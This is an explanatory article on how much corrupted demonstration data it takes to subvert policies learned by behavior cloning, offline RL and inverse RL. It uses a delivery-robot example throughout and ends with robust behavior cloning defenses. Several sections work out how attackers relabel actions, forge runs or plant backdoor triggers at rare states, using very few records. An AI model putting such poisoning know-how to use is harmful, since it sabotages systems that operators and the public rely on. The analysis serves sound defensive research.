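# How much corrupted demonstration data it takes to subvert a policy learned from logs

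## Policies learned from logs and the ways logs are corrupted

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state a robot, vehicle or program can be in. Engineers can train one by trial and error, but where errors are harmful, as in driving or medicine, they often train it on logs of what human operators or earlier programs did. Imitation learning copies the logged behavior, while offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) uses logged rewards to search for better behavior. When training uses only the log, real-world experience can't correct the effect of a false record until someone deploys the policy.

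Logs contain false records because sensors fail, operators make mistakes, and a contributor may want the policy to misbehave. The question of how many bad records it takes to ruin a policy, or to take it over, is partly an old one in statistics and partly a newer one about sequences of decisions. In both, the overall share of bad data matters less than its share at the states and actions an attacker picks.

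### A delivery robot and its log

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to a laboratory. Its state is its position and heading, and its actions are to go forward, turn left, turn right or wait. It earns a reward of 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 at every other step. Each run lasts at most 20 steps, a limit called the horizon, H. A transition is one logged step, consisting of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The transitions of one run form a trajectory, also called an episode, or a demonstration when it is meant to be copied. The log holds 100 trajectories of 20 steps, or 2,000 transitions. Every run passes exactly once through a junction where a right turn leads to the laboratory and a left turn leads to a loading dock, which is too far away for the robot to return and deliver the parcel in time. In the log, 90 runs turn right and 10 turn left.

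The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines the value V(s) of a state as the expected sum of future rewards under a given policy, and Q(s, a) as the same quantity when the first action is fixed at a. If the robot drives competently after the junction, Q(junction, right) is 1 and Q(junction, left) is 0. The suboptimality of a learned policy is the expected return of some comparison policy minus that of the learned policy. A policy that turns right nine times in ten has a suboptimality of 0.1 against one that always turns right.

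Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn from such a log. It is supervised learning with the state as input and the logged action as the label, and it does not use rewards. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) define it as choosing the policy π that minimizes the average of −log π(a|s) over all logged state-action pairs. With a small number of discrete states and actions, the resulting policy matches the observed frequencies, so at the junction it goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. For a continuous action such as speed, if the policy predicts a normal distribution of fixed width, the same minimization gives the average of the logged speeds, which a few extreme values can shift substantially.

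Offline RL estimates Q from the log and then favors actions with high estimates. It uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is the reward it brings plus the value of the state it leads to. A typical algorithm works backward from the last step, so the reward at the laboratory door raises the value of the corridor before it, then of the right turn before that. In the example, offline RL can learn to turn right every time, although the log shows a right turn only nine times in ten. However, it relies on more of what the log contains, and a false value late in a run affects the estimates for every state that leads there.

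Coverage describes how well the log represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. One common measure is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the log. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use it in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*. Suppose two of the 2,000 transitions show the robot entering a service lift. If a policy enters the lift once in every 20-step run, that pair makes up 5% of the policy's steps but 0.1% of the log, a ratio of 50. Some theorems assume uniform coverage, meaning that the log has data in every direction of the feature space. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that, with clean data, covering a single good policy is enough, provided the algorithm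 is cautious about everything else.

Researchers call this caution conservatism, meaning any rule that keeps a learned policy near the data. Without it, an algorithm that looks for the highest estimated value tends to choose actions it has overestimated, which are often those that rarely appear in the log. Yang and colleagues sort the remedies into two families. Value pessimism lowers the estimated value of poorly supported actions; the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, can subtract a penalty from each Q estimate. A policy constraint restricts the policy to actions like those in the data, for example through weighted imitation, which copies logged actions but gives more weight to those that look better than average. Both families rest on the assumption that staying near the log is safe. Yang and colleagues warn that holding a policy close to a corrupted log can pull it away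 from its original purpose, and researchers still disagree about whether conservatism protects or exposes a policy.

### Who can write to the log, and which entries matter

The people who train a policy often did not collect its data. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, describe the community data of LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform: 481 datasets with 22,900 episodes, recorded by practitioners in many settings, with no guarantee that any contributor is trustworthy. The average dataset has about 48 episodes, or 0.2% of the total. Even with so small a share, a contributor who supplies the only demonstrations of a task controls all of the data at the states that only that task visits. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argue that offline RL in general is exposed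 to poisoning because it depends on external datasets whose collectors are unknown.

An attacker or a fault can change any of the four fields of a transition, but which changes matter depends on the learner. The table compares behavior cloning with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline RL algorithm that estimates values and then extracts a policy by weighted imitation.

| Field | A false entry in the robot's log | Behavior cloning | IQL |
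|---|---|---|---|
| State | A position two meters off | Uses it | Uses it for values and policy |
| Action | "Left" in place of "right" | Uses it | Uses it for values and policy |
| Reward | 1 for a parcel that never arrived | Does not use it | Uses it for values |
| Next state | The laboratory in place of the dock | Does not use it | Uses it for values |

In IQL, false rewards and next states affect the policy only through the value estimates, which set how much weight each logged action gets when the policy imitates it. A false reward can make the policy copy the wrong action more strongly, but only if that action is in the log.

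The fields are less separate than the table suggests. Suppose someone relabels 41 of the 90 right turns as "left" and leaves the rest of each record unchanged. The junction now has 51 left turns and 49 right turns, so a clone that takes the most frequent action will drive to the loading dock. For offline RL, the same edit also makes the data wrong about where turns lead, since 41 records now show a left turn leading to the laboratory. But a learner that simply averages rewards will still turn right, because left appears to succeed in 41 of 51 cases (about 0.80) and right in all 49. An attacker who knew that the learner used rewards would have edited something else.

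### Exact models of contamination

A theorem about corrupted data must specify exactly what the adversary may do. The classic specification is a mixture, (1 − ε)P + εZ, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each record comes from the authentic distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Z with probability ε. At ε = 0.05, a log of 2,000 transitions holds about 100 drawn from Z. The adversary can choose any Z but cannot alter the authentic records. The model also assumes that records are drawn independently, but successive steps of one run are not independent. Liu, Tang and colleagues point out this gap between standard robust statistics and imitation learning.

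Most work on policies uses a stronger model of corruption, in which an adversary inspects a clean log of N records and replaces any εN of them with anything, where ε is the contamination rate. For Zhang and colleagues, the records are transitions, and the replacements may contain states and rewards that never occurred together. Liu, Tang and colleagues apply the same model to the state-action pairs of demonstrations, with ε below 0.5.

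Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that this stronger adversary has two advantages over Huber's. It sees the actual sample before it acts, and it can remove good data as well as add bad data. Removal matters a great deal at rarely visited states. If only 10 of the 2,000 transitions show the robot at a fire door, adding 10 corrupted records there raises the contamination at that state to 50%, while replacing the original 10 raises it to 100% and leaves no honest data there for any estimator to use.

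Seeing the data before corrupting it may help an attacker less than expected. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that Huber's model is equivalent to its adaptive variant, in which the adversary sees the sample before adding anything to it. The equivalence concerns which statistical tasks are possible at all, so a particular algorithm could still do worse against an attacker who has read its training data.

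An attack can look much larger or smaller depending on whether corruption is counted in transitions or trajectories, so a figure such as "2% corruption" means little without its unit. The 41 relabeled turns are 2.05% of the transitions, but each is in a different run, so they affect 41% of the trajectories. A 1% limit allows an attacker to corrupt either 20 transitions or one trajectory. With 20 transitions, the attacker can choose only ones at the junction, where they make up a fifth of the data. One forged trajectory that resembles the others puts a single bad record there. A forged run that waits at the junction for all 20 steps would put 20 there, but a human reading the log might notice.

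The two cases also differ in timing. Liu, Cullen and colleagues use "transition-level poisoning" for edits made after collection, which change only the chosen steps. Their trajectory-level poisoning happens during collection, when one intervention can alter everything that follows. For example, if someone swaps two floor markers halfway through a run, the robot goes to the dock, and every later record in that run accurately describes what the misdirected robot did. It would be hard to say how many of those transitions are corrupt, so they count altered trajectories. In both cases they allow up to r additions, deletions or alterations, where r is an absolute number rather than a fraction.

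Ye and colleagues also assume an adversary who interferes during collection, changing the reward and the next state before the data collector sees them. They measure the total size of the distortion rather than the number of altered records. For each logged state and action, they compare the Bellman target, meaning the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, under the true and corrupted environments. The cumulative corruption ζ bounds the sum of the absolute differences over all n episodes and H steps. In a log of 2,000 records, ζ is 20 whether 40 targets are off by 0.5 or all 2,000 are off by 0.01, even though the share of altered records is 2% in the first case and 100% in the second. Ye and colleagues convert between ζ and the corrupted share ε with ε = ζ/(nH), which gives 1% here, the same as if 20 records were each off by a full unit. The advantage of ζ is that it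 covers many slight errors, such as those from a slightly wrong model of the environment, as well as a few large ones.

Papers define ζ differently, so its values can't be compared across papers without checking the definitions. Yang and colleagues add a second term for corrupted states and actions, the logarithm of the largest ratio, in either direction, between an action's true probability at a state and its frequency in the corrupted log. This term is zero when states and actions are clean. At the junction, the relabeling raised left turns from 10% to 51%, a ratio of 5.1, so each record there would add about 1.63 to the total.

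### The breakdown point

In statistics, an estimator's breakdown point measures how much contamination it can tolerate. It is the smallest fraction k/n such that altering k of the n values can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983.

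Suppose the log contains speeds of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 centimeters per second at the same bend. The mean and the median are both 50. If a lost decimal point turns the 52 into 5,200, the mean jumps to 1,079.6 but the median remains 50. A larger error could move the mean without limit. If the 51 also becomes 5,100, the median is still 50, and an attacker who alters any two of the five values cannot move it outside the range from 48 to 52. Altering three values can move it arbitrarily far. The breakdown point, the smallest fraction of altered values that can move an estimate without limit, is therefore 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. In large samples these approach 0 and 1/2. Some texts, including the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), instead report the largest fraction that an estimator tolerates, which here is 0 for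 the mean and 2/5 for the median.

Altering half of the values is enough to move the estimate arbitrarily far for any estimator that follows shifts, meaning that its estimate rises by 1,000 when every value rises by 1,000. The lecture notes contain a short proof. Suppose a huge number λ is added to three of six speeds. The resulting sample differs in three values from the original, and also in three values from a sample with λ added to all six. If altering three values could move the estimate by at most M, the estimate for the mixed sample would have to lie within M of both the original estimate and the original estimate plus λ, which is impossible once λ exceeds 2M. When half of the data supports one answer and half supports another, nothing in the data shows which half is corrupted. For an odd number of values, the half rounds up, so the limit for five values is three.

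The proof depends on shifts, and Davies and Gather show that the limit no longer holds without them. An estimator that always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1, as does one that restricts its answer to a known range, because corrupted data cannot push either to infinity. A robot has only four actions and the return of a run lies between 0 and 1, so in this strict sense its policy can never break down. A policy that always waits is also perfectly robust, even though it never delivers anything. Work on policies therefore defines breakdown as a change in the chosen action, or as suboptimality above a stated level, instead of requiring the estimate to move arbitrarily far.

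The limit of one half applies to the worst case, in which the bad records imitate a coherent alternative. Davies and Gather remark that if a small set of points lies close to a straight line, it may be possible to find the line even when the other 99% of the data is plain noise. Bad demonstrations that disagree with one another may therefore do far less harm than an equal number that all show the same wrong action, such as "left".

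Corruption harms an estimator even below the breakdown point. For normally distributed data with unit variance, Kamath bounds the median's error by a constant times (1/√n + ε), for ε under one third. More data shrinks the first term but not ε, the corrupted fraction, so some error remains however long the log is. Zhang and colleagues prove that in offline RL the unavoidable loss also grows with the dimension of the problem.

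A policy's robustness depends on how easily corrupted data can break the estimate for each state and action, and those estimates can rest on very few records. Only 10 transitions in the robot's log show a left turn at the junction. Suppose an offline RL algorithm averages their outcomes and sets no cap on rewards. If one of those ten transitions has a false reward of 100, the average value of turning left becomes 10, against 1 for turning right, and the robot goes to the loading dock every time. That takes one altered transition in 2,000, or 0.05%. Using the median of the ten outcomes instead of the average would have prevented this.

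### What it means to subvert a policy

An attacker may simply want the policy to fail. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies this aim under availability in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, meaning that the system stops being useful to the people who rely on it. For a policy, the natural measure is the drop in expected return.

Other attackers want a particular behavior. NIST calls this targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen inputs. In a policy, the target can be one action at one state or a complete policy of the attacker's choosing. Return is a poor measure of whether such an attack succeeds. If two corridors to the laboratory are equally long, an attacker can make the robot pass a certain office without it missing a delivery. Success depends on how closely the robot's actions match the attacker's plan.

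A backdoor is behavior that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The attacker needs both access to the training data and a way to show the trigger to the finished system, and NIST identifies backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both. An ordinary test will not reveal a backdoor, because the policy performs normally until the trigger appears. Success therefore has to be measured both with and without the trigger. A contamination rate that is harmless by one measure can be more than enough by another.

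Much bad data does not come from an attacker. Liu, Tang and colleagues mention experts who make mistakes or face cases too hard for them, and recording systems that contaminate good demonstrations by accident or on purpose. When a driver takes a wrong turn and it is logged correctly, the log is an accurate record of poor behavior. Such a record harms behavior cloning, which copies whatever behavior is in the log, but it can help offline RL, because it correctly shows that a left turn ends at the loading dock with no reward. A broken sensor or a forged entry makes the record itself false, which can mislead both kinds of learner.

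Honest errors also tend to land in different places from malicious ones. If 41 random faults fall evenly over the 2,000 transitions, about two land at the junction, whereas an attacker would put all 41 there. Models that let an adversary choose which records to corrupt therefore overestimate the harm from ordinary noise, and experiments with random noise are a poor guide to the harm from attacks. Honest errors can still make an attack easier. If all 100 drivers had turned right, an attacker would have needed to relabel 51 turns to win the majority at the junction, but ten honest mistakes reduced that number to 41.

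## What corrupted demonstrations do to a cloned policy

Behavior cloning copies the mix of actions in the data at each state, so the harm from a bad demonstration depends on how many good ones share its states. With finitely many states and unlimited data, a short calculation gives the exact effect. The calculation is original, not a published theorem.

### How much of each state an attacker controls

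Suppose an attacker adds records until they make up a fraction ε of all transitions. The expert visits state s with probability p(s), and a poisoned record falls there with probability q(s). Honest records at s then make up (1 − ε)p(s) of the log and poisoned ones εq(s). The contamination at s is

c(s) = εq(s) / ((1 − ε)p(s) + εq(s)).

The clone therefore follows the expert's action probabilities with weight 1 − c(s) and the attacker's with weight c(s).

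To get the average contamination over the states the expert visits, multiply c(s) by p(s) and sum. Dropping εq(s) from the denominator can only make each term larger, and what remains is εq(s)/(1 − ε). Since q sums to at most 1, the average is at most ε/(1 − ε), or 1.01% when ε is 1%. The number of states does not appear in the result, so a policy with ten million states is no worse off on average than one with ten. (A slightly longer argument lowers the limit to ε itself. If the attacker can also delete one honest record for each one added, the limit is about 2ε.)

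The effect at a single state can be larger than the average. If the attacker puts every poisoned record at s, so that q(s) = 1, the poison makes up at least half of the data there whenever p(s) is at most ε/(1 − ε). Below that threshold, a clone that takes the most frequent action takes the attacker's action every time it reaches s. The attacker can also split the records among many rare states, as long as the expert's total visit frequency across them is at most ε/(1 − ε).

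In the delivery robot's log, 10 of the 2,000 transitions are at the fire door. Suppose the robot goes forward in all ten. Adding 11 records of a left turn there would make turning left the most common action at the door, and the added records would be 0.55% of the enlarged log. A clone that samples its actions would still agree with the expert on 99.7% of the expert's steps, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably miss the problem.

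States that the expert never visits take even less poisoned data to corrupt. In these states p(s) is 0, so one poisoned record brings the contamination to 100%. The average weights each state by the expert's visits, so it leaves these states out.

### How errors add up over an episode

Once deployed, a clone visits the states its own actions lead to, which may differ from the expert's. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors therefore compound, and gave a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. If the clone errs with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the reward for the remaining H − t + 1 steps.

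If 1% of actions are wrong, a 100-step episode has no wrong actions with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table shows this calculation for three horizons, with each good step worth 1.

| Steps in the episode | Chance of no wrong action | Expected loss if the clone never recovers | Expected loss if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
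| 500 | 0.7% | 402 | 5 |

When the horizon grows fivefold, from 20 steps to 100, the unrecoverable loss grows about nineteenfold. Beyond 100 steps, the loss grows more slowly because it can't exceed the number of steps in the episode.

The quadratic bound is tight in the worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a decision process with three states is enough to reach it. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves the corresponding bound for tasks without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In these tasks the loss grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

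The loss from a mistake depends heavily on whether it is recoverable. Foster and colleagues define μ as the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterward. At the robot's junction, μ is 1, the entire return, because the loading dock is too far away. In a wide hall, a step to the side might lose almost nothing. The total loss is at most μ times the expected number of wrong actions, and this bound is linear in H when μ is a small constant.

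But that count covers wrong actions at the states the clone reaches, while training on the log only limits errors at the states the expert reached. An expert who drifts toward a wall can steer back, but the clone learns to do this only if the log contains examples. The linear guarantee that Foster and colleagues quote is for online imitation, in which the expert labels the states the learner visits during training, and this doesn't happen with a fixed log. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs.

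An attacker can use this gap. Suppose no honest run goes past the fire door. Eleven corrupted records make the robot turn through the door, and one more at each of the next ten states steers it wherever the attacker likes. These 21 records, about 1% of the log, can turn a mistake the robot might have recovered from into a permanent one.

On clean data, recent theory shows that errors can compound more slowly than the early bounds suggested. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm beats H² without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert. Foster and colleagues show that when a deterministic expert is cloned with log loss, the reward lost is at most linear in H if the set of candidate policies contains the expert's and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they found that the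 share of available reward lost did not grow with the horizon. These results help little with a poisoned log, because the guarantee is about copying whoever produced the data, which here is a mixture of the expert and the attacker.

In continuous control, error can grow much faster than quadratically with H. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for a broad class of simple cloning methods it can grow exponentially, however well the method fits the expert's data. For example, if the dynamics double any deviation at each step, a one-millimeter error exceeds one meter after ten steps. Errors can compound this way without an attacker, but the compounding makes a small biased error in the logged actions far more useful to one.

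### Complete bad runs do less harm than edited labels

Compounding depends on the kind of corruption as well as its amount. Suppose the attacker contributes complete runs that really took place, so that each logged action did lead to the logged next state. Suppose also that the clone samples its actions and can use a different rule at each time step. At the first step, its states match those in the log. If they match at step t, then choosing actions at the logged frequencies reproduces the logged state-action pairs, and the real dynamics carry the robot to the logged states at step t + 1. By induction, the clone visits every state exactly as often as the log does. Its expected return is

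(1 − ε) × the expert's return + ε × the attacker's return,

where ε is now the fraction of trajectories.

The loss is therefore linear in ε and does not compound. If 1% of the 100-step runs are worthless from start to finish, the clone loses one step's worth of reward on average. If someone relabels the actions in 1% of the transitions along good runs, the loss can be the 37 steps in the table. The induction then fails because the false action would not have led to the logged next state. At the same nominal rate of 1%, someone who can edit labels can therefore be far more dangerous than someone who can only drive badly.

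The linear result holds only for a clone that samples its actions. A clone that always takes the most frequent action may ignore the corrupted demonstrations entirely, or follow them every time at a state where they are the majority.

### Why a single record can be enough

Real policies rarely store a separate entry for every state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so a false record at one state can change the action at another, and the limit of ε/(1 − ε) no longer applies.

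The simplest case is a policy that sets speed in proportion to the free distance ahead, with the proportion fitted by least squares. Suppose 99 honest records show a speed of 10 centimeters per second with one meter free, and one false record shows the robot standing still with 20 meters free. The fitted proportion is the sum of distance times speed divided by the sum of squared distances, or 990/499. With one meter free, the robot now moves at about 2 centimeters per second, although all 99 records at that distance show 10.

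Statisticians call a record with an unusual input a leverage point, and a bad leverage point if its output also departs from the pattern of the majority. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) warns that bad leverage points pull the least-squares line toward themselves, so they often don't stand out when an analyst checks the fit.

Minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones helps only if the free distance in the false record is small enough. In the example, lowering the proportion by one unit adds 1 to the error on each of the 99 honest records and removes 20 from the error on the false one, so the best fit stays at 10. If the false record lists 100 meters free, the same change removes 100, more than the 99 it adds, so the best fit drops to zero and the robot stands still everywhere.

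According to *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), both methods have a breakdown point of 1/n for n records, the same as a plain average, so it approaches zero as the log grows.

Log loss over discrete actions has the same weakness, because −log π(a|s) has no upper limit. If a good policy gives probability zero to an action that appears even once in the log, its loss is infinite and training won't select it, however well it fits the rest of the data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can make the learned policy arbitrarily bad when no candidate policy represents the data exactly.

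They also prove that ruling out zero probabilities isn't enough. A version of their construction fits the delivery robot. Suppose training must choose between two policies, using 100 honest runs and one forged run of 20 steps:

- Policy A matches the honest runs perfectly but gives each action in the forged run a probability of 1/100.
- Policy B matches the forged run perfectly but turns right at the junction with a probability of only 0.8.

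Policy A's loss on the forged run is 20 × log 100, or about 92. Policy B's loss is log(1/0.8), or 0.22, on each honest run, about 22 in total. Training therefore produces B, and the robot fails one delivery in five because of a single forged run in 101. With these numbers, the forged run outweighs up to 412 honest ones. A policy flexible enough to fit both kinds of run would avoid this tradeoff, which is why the problem did not appear in the finite-state calculation.

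In general, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error of log-loss cloning can be about H × log W times that of the best available policy, where 1/W is the lowest probability a candidate gives to a logged action. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For any method that adds up separate losses for each step, the worst-case error is larger than the best policy's by a factor proportional to H, even with unlimited data.

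The factor shrinks to a constant if training compares whole runs with a bounded score. Rohatgi and colleagues use a score between −1 and 1 for each run. In the example, the forged run then counts 1 against policy A, while the 100 honest runs together count about 5.6 in its favor, so training selects A. But the method has to search over pairs of policies, which they consider computationally impractical for large policy classes.

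One bad record does not always ruin a clone. A large network may fit an odd record without changing much elsewhere, and limits on speed and steering cap what a single action can do. But because the breakdown point is zero, no contamination rate is safe for every dataset. Collecting more data at the same contamination rate may not help either. When Liu, Tang and colleagues corrupted 15% of the actions, plain cloning did not improve with more records.

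### Random errors and errors with a direction

The clone's method of choosing an action determines how much it matters whether the wrong records agree. Suppose a state has four possible actions and every honest record contains "right". If every wrong record contains "left", a clone that picks the most frequent action fails once wrong records exceed half of the records for that state. If the wrong records are split evenly among the other three actions, the clone still picks "right" until they reach three quarters.

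A clone that samples its actions doesn't get this benefit. If 10% of the demonstrated actions are wrong, about 10% of its own will be too, whether or not the errors are all the same, and the table above shows how quickly even a 1% error rate can spoil an episode. Choosing the most frequent action is therefore an easy defense against scattered mistakes, but it fails at any state where most of the demonstrations have been corrupted to show the same wrong action.

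With continuous actions and squared loss, a cloned policy learns the average demonstrated action for each situation, so equally common errors of plus and minus 20 cancel as data accumulates. An error of plus 20 in a tenth of the records shifts the average by 2. Errors that look random often shift the average too. Suppose a joint accepts commands from −1 to 1 and the expert uses 0.9. If a fault replaces 20% of the commands with values drawn uniformly from that range, the false values average zero and the clone learns 0.72. Some tasks will tolerate a command that is a fifth too weak, but a walking robot may fall over.

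### Poisoned demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

Some imitation methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning, infer a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then train a policy to maximize it, rather than copying actions. False demonstrations can therefore lead them to infer the wrong reward, and the error carries over to states that no demonstration visited.

A common version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that an expert produces a run with probability proportional to the exponential of the run's total reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as being near a hazard. Fitting the weights produces a policy whose average feature counts match those in the log.

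In a 2025 University of Waterloo thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah tested this method with sets of 1,000 demonstrations, some of them malicious. The attacker knew the true reward and the environment's dynamics, and used an optimization program to find the behavior with the lowest true return among those whose average feature counts stayed within a set distance of the expert's. As a control, Alipanah used random behavior under the same distance limit.

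One test environment was CliffWorld, a grid where, over ten steps, the agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for stepping off a cliff, and loses 1 for every move. Replacing 10% of the demonstrations with malicious ones lowered the final policy's return about as much as replacing 50% with random ones. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), a poster on the same work, puts the drop at about 10 points.

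A theorem in the thesis helps explain the size of the drop. If the learned policy matches the log's feature counts exactly, its true return is the weighted average of the expert's return and the attacker's, as it is for a clone trained on complete runs. A loss of 10 points from 10% of the runs then implies that the malicious runs were about 100 points worse than the expert's. So the method did not amplify the effect of the malicious runs. The attack worked because a few steps off a cliff reduce the return so much, and because the attacker used the permitted distance much more efficiently than random behavior did. The comparison with random data is only approximate, since the formula implies that a malicious run is five times as harmful as a random one, while Alipanah elsewhere puts the difference at up to three times.

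The same formula shows that the loss a disguised attacker causes can't exceed the poisoned share times the permitted distance in feature counts times the length of the true reward weight vector. This fits Alipanah and Pant's report that performance declines nearly linearly as either the share or the distance grows. They also found that demonstrations closely mimicking the expert did limited damage even when they made up much of the data.

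Damage was milder in the second environment, Four Rooms, which has more states, 50 steps per run and a hazard that subtracts only 3 points. Both environments are small grids, and an attacker with less knowledge would probably do worse, so the 10% figure is weak evidence of the threshold for a real robot.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) had earlier optimized demonstrations against the same kind of learner, in a setting where several people teach one robot and each wants it to serve their own preferences. A person who exaggerates to get a larger share of the robot's help corrupts the data even if they don't intend sabotage.

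An obvious response is to filter out suspicious runs. Alipanah tried a preliminary version of this by training a network to compress each run into a short vector. The expert and malicious runs formed clearly separate clusters in Four Rooms but overlapped in CliffWorld, where the attack did more harm.

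## Imitation methods that tolerate corrupted or low-quality demonstrations

Plain cloning is sensitive to extreme records. One remedy is to replace its average loss with a statistic that a minority of records can't move far. Another is to identify the reliable demonstrations and down-weight or drop the rest. Identifying them usually requires information from outside the log, such as a few verified runs or a chance to test the policy. This information matters most when bad records outnumber good ones.

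### Median-of-means

Median-of-means is a compromise between the mean and the median. It splits the data at random into batches of equal size, averages each batch, and takes the median of those averages.

Suppose the log contains nine speeds for the same bend, randomly split into three batches: 48, 50 and 49; 52, 51 and 50; and 47, 53 and 50. The batch averages are 49, 51 and 50. Their median, which serves as the estimate, is 50, and so is the overall mean. If a fault turns the 50 in the second batch into 5,000, the overall mean jumps to 600 and the second batch average to 1,701, but the median of the batch averages is still 50. A second such error in the same batch would do no further harm, but one in another batch would ruin the estimate because two of the three averages would then be wrong.

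The plain median of the nine speeds would survive four errors, more than the median of the batch averages, but batching helps when the typical value differs from the average. If 70% of runs deliver their parcel, the median outcome is 1, the same as if every run had succeeded, whereas the averages of batches of 20 runs cluster around 0.7. A policy's losses are similarly lopsided. Most steps down a corridor are easy to predict, so the median loss of single steps is close to zero whatever the policy does at the junction. Larger batches bring the median of their averages closer to the overall average, but each bad record then spoils more good ones.

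### Robust Behavior Cloning

Liu, Tang and colleagues apply this idea to imitation in a method called Robust Behavior Cloning. They divide the N state-action pairs into batches of size b and compute a policy's average log loss, ℓ_j(π), on each batch j. The batch size must be at most 1/(3ε), where ε is the fraction of pairs that are corrupted. The εN corrupted pairs can fall in at most εN of the N/b batches, so the share of batches with any corruption is at most εb, which is no more than one third.

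| Contamination rate | Largest batch allowed | Most batches that corruption can touch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 33% |
| 5% | 6 | 30% |
| 10% | 3 | 30% |
| 15% | 2 | 30% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |

When 20% of the data is corrupted, each batch holds a single record, so nothing is averaged. Above one third, no batch size satisfies the rule, although the paper's definition of corruption allows any rate below one half.

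The method then compares policies in pairs. It chooses the policy π that solves

minimize over π, maximize over π′: the median over batches of ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′).

For each candidate π, the inner step finds the rival π′ that beats it by the largest margin in the median batch. The outer step picks the candidate whose best rival wins by the smallest margin. Liu and colleagues assume a finite set of candidate policies, Π, that includes the expert's own. The expert's policy is therefore always available as a rival, and a candidate that fits typical batches much worse will lose to it.

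In the previous section's example, plain cloning chose policy B over the better policy A because one forged run added 92 to A's loss. That run makes up 20 of 2,020 transitions, or about 1%, so batches can hold 33 records. At most 20 of the 61 batches contain a forged record. Policy A has the lower loss in any batch with no forged record and at least one record from the junction, which describes about 59% of random batches. The median therefore favors A, however large the forged loss is.

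Exact minimization is impractical with neural networks, so Liu and colleagues use a heuristic with two networks, one for π and one for π′. Each iteration shuffles the data into new batches and finds the batch with the median loss difference. It then takes one gradient step on π to lower that batch's difference and one on π′ to raise it. Their experiments used squared error instead of log loss, and several batches around the median to speed up training. Reaching 95% of the expert's performance still took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as it did with plain cloning on clean data.

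### The error that remains

The guarantee concerns the total variation distance between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they have no overlap. Averaged over the states the expert visits, the squared distance is at most of order log|Π|/N + τ, with high probability. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the suboptimality is then at most of order

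(1 − γ)^(−2) × √(log|Π|/N + τ).

The first term under the root shrinks as the log grows, at the same rate as for cloning on clean data. The second, τ, is the final value of the min-max objective. Liu and colleagues attribute part of it to imperfect optimization, and another part is of order 1/b, which they equate with order ε. More data doesn't reduce the 1/b part, so the bound still allows an error of order √ε even with an infinite log.

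The bound is hard to use because it is so loose. With γ = 0.99, an infinite log and ε = 5%, and ignoring the unspecified constants, it is 10,000 × √0.05, or about 2,200, although no policy can earn more than 100. It falls below 100 only when the contamination rate is below about 0.01%. The theorem is better evidence of how the error scales than of how much corruption a policy can tolerate.

A short calculation (not from the paper) shows what the part of order 1/b means in practice. Suppose two policies differ only at one state. They tie in every batch that has no record of that state, and if most batches have none, the median difference is zero. With b = 6, this happens whenever the state makes up less than about 11% of the log. The junction makes up 5%. If the engineers in the forged-run example had guessed a contamination rate of 5% and used batches of six, policies A and B would have tied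 in about 69% of batches, and the objective could not have separated them.

Small batches therefore hide errors in rare states, which is where an attacker would work. In the original log, relabeling 41 right turns, or 2.05% of the transitions, made "left" the majority action at the junction. That corruption rate allows batches of 16, so 1/b is about 0.06. A policy that always turns left at the junction and is otherwise perfect has an average squared distance of 0.05 from an expert that always turns right there. The policy never delivers a parcel, but its error is still within order 1/b.

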